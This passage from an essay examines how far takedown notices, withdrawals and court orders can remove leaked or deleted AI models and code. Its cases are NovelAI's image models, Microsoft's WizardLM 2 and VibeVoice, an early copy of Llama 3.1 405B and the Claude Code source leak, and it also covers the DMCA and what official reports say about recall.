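| WizardLM 2, April 2024 | Language models released without a required test | About 280 GB for the largest | Hours | No known removal of re-uploads | Copies on GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (unconfirmed) | A language model, one day early | 764 GB | 1 day, by releasing it | A Hugging Face page disappeared | Meta's official release |
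| VibeVoice, September 2025 | A speech model | About 18 GB for the larger version | About 10 days | No known removal of re-uploads | Copies of the weights and code |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code, no weights | 60 MB | About 1 day | GitHub disabled over 8,100 repositories and restored all but 97 | Other copies and a rewritten version |

### NovelAI's notices

In early October 2022, an intruder got into private code repositories belonging to Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, and its image models and source code were soon circulating by torrent. The files were much smaller than LLaMA's. In one Hugging Face copy, LibreSD's *NovelAI*, they range from 2.13 to 7.7 gigabytes. A 4.27-gigabyte model takes about six and a half minutes to download at 11 MB/s, the speed Shawn Presser reported for the LLaMA torrent.

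Hugging Face logged a notice from NovelAI on 22 November. Anlatan's notice to GitHub, dated 30 November, concerned a repository that linked to the leaked software (GitHub, 2022). Meta's complaint against llama-dl was similar, but the repository Anlatan reported also contained some of NovelAI's server code. This gave Anlatan a much firmer claim than Meta, since copyright clearly covers source code that programmers write.

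Anlatan wrote that this was the second time it had caught the same user distributing its model and code. It listed 23 forks. Sixteen had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven had "ImageAI", which suggests that the owner renamed the repository after most people had copied it. GitHub gave at least some of the owners a chance to edit their repositories before disabling anything.

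Copies of the models lasted much longer on Hugging Face. An upload that the user SurpassHR labeled "NovelAI Leak" in *ModelBackup* was still there about two years later. Anyone at NovelAI or Hugging Face could have found it by searching for those words. It is unclear whether NovelAI ever reported it.

NovelAI eventually gave away the weights of *nai-anime-v1-full*, which it described as its oldest anime model, for research and personal use. The model's history begins on 20 August, apparently in 2024. This model is probably the leaked one or a close relative, because an anonymous guide to a later model, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, identifies the leaked model as V1, and the leaked files have names such as "animefull".

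The notices could therefore have protected the model for at most 21 months, from November 2022 to August 2024. That might still have been worthwhile for a company selling pictures made with the model. NovelAI has not published figures showing whether it lost subscribers because of the leak or regained any because of the notices.

### Two models that Microsoft withdrew

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, the successor to a LLaMA-based chatbot called WizardLM, in April 2024. They deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, and 404 Media concluded that nobody could now remove it from the internet.

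A few hours were enough even for the largest version, which had 141 billion weights:

- size at 16 bits: 141 billion × 2 bytes = 282 GB,
- download at 40 MB/s: about 2 hours,
- download at 11 MB/s: about 7 hours.

Microsoft had released WizardLM 2 under Apache 2.0, so it had no evident grounds for a takedown notice. Hugging Face's takedown log, which runs to July 2024, lists none from Microsoft. WizardLM 2 is therefore an example of a developer deleting only its own copy.

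The same thing happened with VibeVoice, which generates conversations of up to 90 minutes between as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025, then deleted the larger model from Hugging Face and took down the code on GitHub on 4 September. The next day, Microsoft (2025) said that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", without giving examples.

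A Hugging Face user had uploaded a full copy of the larger model by 4 September, and others copied that. Someone also republished the code, and unofficial software for fine-tuning the model appeared on 6 September. Microsoft's MIT license allowed all of this. Microsoft did stop distributing a tool it considered misused, and newcomers no longer found the larger model on the official page.

These examples may make withdrawal look less effective than it usually is. When a developer deletes an obscure model that nobody has saved, the deletion goes unreported. WizardLM 2 and VibeVoice came from Microsoft, and hobbyists were keen to try them. A fair success rate would include the models that disappeared unnoticed, but nobody appears to have counted them.

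### The early copy of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, may have leaked the day before its release. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that someone had "allegedly leaked" it on Hugging Face and that people could download it through 4chan. In *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, NewBeeNLP gave its size as 763.84 gigabytes and guessed that the owner of the Hugging Face page had failed to make it private in time. Both sources are weak, and Meta does not appear to have confirmed the leak.

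The reported size is plausible. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up 810 billion bytes. If the reported figure uses gigabytes of 1,073,741,824 bytes, it equals 820 billion bytes, about 1% more. But anyone can make a file of the right size, and nobody has published a comparison with Meta's official weights, as people did for LLaMA.

The Hugging Face page soon disappeared, though it is unclear who removed it. The removal made little difference because Meta released the model on 23 July 2024, the day after the alleged leak, according to the license on Hugging Face. Downloading 820 gigabytes at 11 MB/s takes almost 21 hours, so many people who started with the leaked copy would have finished at about the time the official one came out. The leaked copy mainly let them avoid sharing their contact details, which Meta required for the official one.

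### Claude Code and the 8,100 repositories

The best-documented takedown of 2026 concerned software rather than a model. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and sends requests to Anthropic's models, which stay on Anthropic's servers. On 31 March, Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reported that the company had exposed the program's source code. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that Anthropic exposed it by mistake in a 59.8-megabyte file. Someone could download the file in about five seconds at 11 MB/s, but would still need a model to make the program useful.

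After Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice, GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. These included nirholas/claude-code, a copy of Anthropic's leaked code, and its entire fork network. Many of the others were legitimate forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. One belonged to a developer known as Theo, who had used it only to propose a change to a file and had none of the leaked code. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown an abuse of the DMCA.

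Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others. Only 97 of roughly 8,100 repositories, or 1.2%, therefore stayed disabled. (Jenkins refers to 8,100 notices in the title, but that is the number of repositories. GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in the whole of 2025.)

GitHub promised in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) not to disable forks automatically unless the copyright owner explicitly included them. It later made an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, which lets an owner include all the forks with one sentence. GitHub had used this exception against llama-dl. Anthropic had already relied on it in March 2025, when GitHub applied the company's notice to 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025).

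The exception works reasonably well when most people fork a project just to keep a copy, as they probably did with llama-dl. The Claude Code fork network evidently mixed leaked code with ordinary work, so a statement about "all or most" of the forks could not have been accurate. GitHub did not catch this because it does not examine forks itself.

Publicity helped Theo and the others get their repositories back quickly. A counter-notice would have kept them waiting at least 10 business days, and few people send one. TorrentFreak reported that users contested or owners retracted just 35 notices in 2023, which kept 65 repositories online out of more than 20,500 affected. Large removals have since become more common. According to GitHub's figures, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, an average of 17.8 per notice, compared with 10.5 in 2021.

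The leaked code stayed available and, according to CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak*, kept spreading despite the takedown requests. Overnight, the developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. More than 100,000 people bookmarked the result, Claw-Code, and it was still on GitHub on 30 April.

Jenkins thinks Claw-Code may be a derivative work that infringes Anthropic's copyright, though no court has tested this. Anthropic's claim also has a weakness, because Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code and US copyright requires a human author. Developers have no equally quick way to rewrite a set of weights. The closest equivalent is to train another model on the original's answers, as Stanford did with Alpaca, which produces only an imitation.

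### What removal can change

The best evidence suggests that removal makes files harder to download. When GitHub disables a repository, its address stops working for everybody, including people who would not know how to find a torrent. There is no measure of how many of them give up and how many find another copy.

A fall in downloads after a takedown notice would not prove that the notice caused it. Monthly downloads of miqu's original files fell by more than 99% between mid-2024 and April 2025, although nobody had removed them. If Mistral had sent a notice in mid-2024, people might have attributed the fall to the notice. A proper test would compare downloads of a removed model and all its known copies with downloads of a similar model that stayed up. Hugging Face and GitHub have many of the necessary records, but neither appears to have published such a comparison.

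Removal may also discourage companies and universities that want to avoid legal trouble, but the evidence is indirect. The Vicuna team at first published only delta weights, and Stanford asked Meta before sharing Alpaca's weights. Both were responding to LLaMA's license, however, and Stanford's project came out a week before Meta's notice to GitHub. Other institutions were less cautious. Featherless AI offered a conversion of miqu to paying customers, and academic researchers tested a copy when they studied how to trace a model's ancestry. There seems to be no survey of corporate lawyers or university research offices that shows how often a notice changes a decision.

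Whether removal slows the spread of a model depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose *n* people have downloaded a file and each has the same independent chance *p* of uploading it again. The chance of at least one new upload is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each downloader has a 1% chance of sharing the file again, the chance that at least one will is 39% after 50 downloads and 99% after 500. These numbers are invented, and people who rush to download a leak are probably more likely than most to share it. In this example, a host that acts after 50 downloads has a fair chance of stopping the public spread, while one that acts after 500 has almost none. Microsoft removed WizardLM 2 after a few hours, and GitHub acted against copies of Claude Code within about a day, but both were too late.

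Removal can still slow people down after that point, because they have to find the new address and careful downloaders have to check that the files are genuine. Within a single host, one notice can remove many copies. TorrentFreak reports that users saved lists of links from RARBG, a torrent site that closed in 2023, to hundreds of GitHub repositories, and that a single request removed most of them. But that example only covers repositories on GitHub, and nobody has measured how long a notice delays people who want a particular model.

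The claim with the least support is that removal greatly reduces the number of copies in existence. A host that deletes a repository removes only its own copy, and everyone who downloaded the files still has them. Private copies disappear mainly when people lose interest and need the disk space. People are more likely to delete an 800-gigabyte model than a 4-gigabyte one, though quantization can reduce the space that even a large model takes up.

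### Whether notices draw attention to the files

Some critics argue that trying to remove something only makes more people look for it. This is often called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose 2003 lawsuit over an aerial photograph of her house brought the picture a huge audience.

There are signs that removal, or the expectation of it, drew attention to the material or led people to offer alternatives. When Hugging Face publicly asked about Meta's notice, the uploader replied with directions to other copies of LLaMA. 404 Media wrote about WizardLM 2 mainly because Microsoft had deleted it. Jin rewrote Claude Code partly because programmers expected Anthropic to take action against direct copies, and the rewrite, Claw-Code, became one of the most popular projects on GitHub.

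Leaks attract attention even without takedown notices. Presser's tweet about the LLaMA mirror had already drawn a large audience two weeks before Meta's notice to GitHub. Axios reported the Claude Code leak the day before PiunikaWeb reported the takedown. Miqu became popular although Mistral never publicly asked anyone to remove it. A notice probably adds little publicity to a leak that is already famous. The owner risks more by sending one about a leak that few people have noticed, because GitHub and Hugging Face both publish the notices they receive.

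### What official reports say about recall

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that developers who publish weights cannot take back access to them. Hosts such as Hugging Face can remove a model, but people who have already downloaded it can share it in other ways, including by torrent.

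The NTIA nevertheless advised against restricting open weights then, because it found too little evidence that they posed greater risks than closed models and existing technology. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to certain models. Given the agency's conclusions about recall, such a restriction would work mainly on models not yet released.

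The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, its 2026 edition and the NTIA report all found no way to withdraw every existing copy of a published model. They base this conclusion on how file copying works, but do not measure how much use a removal prevents.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall aims to get it back from those using it, take it out of service or disable it. Under the Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to do either. Microsoft could withdraw VibeVoice in this sense by deleting its own copy, but it could not have recalled the copies on other people's computers, even at the Commission's request.

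### What a court order to delete a model could reach

A US court that finds copyright infringement can forbid further copying and, in its final judgment, order the destruction of copies made or used unlawfully. The owner of leaked weights would first have to persuade the court that copyright covers them.

Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties to the case, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and actively works with them. If Meta had sued Presser and won, the court could have ordered Presser to delete the mirror. Someone who had downloaded the torrent independently could have kept their copy without violating that order, even after reading about it in the news. Meta would have had to sue that person separately.

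Meta would first have had to identify the people who had copies. Section 512 lets a copyright owner get a subpoena that requires a host to identify a user accused of infringement. That can work for someone who uploads a model to an account, though the host may have only a throwaway email address. It doesn't work for someone who saved the file but never posted it, because there is no upload to trace.

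Courts can also issue orders against hosts, which a host can't simply decline as it can a takedown notice. If a host has kept its safe harbor, a court can usually order it to block particular material or close a user's account, and can order other measures if these are not enough. A court can also order an internet provider to block a specific foreign site. For a host or downloader abroad, though, the owner may need to persuade a local court, which would decide who owns the weights under its own law.

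Deletion orders work best when one company has all the copies. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures, and to confirm this under oath. Everalbum knew where its models were and faced penalties if it lied. After a leak, a judge could demand the same from each defendant, but would have little way to check whether a defendant had kept a copy on a disconnected drive. The judge would also have to decide whether the order covered fine-tuned and merged versions, and people who have those versions may not know where the weights came from.
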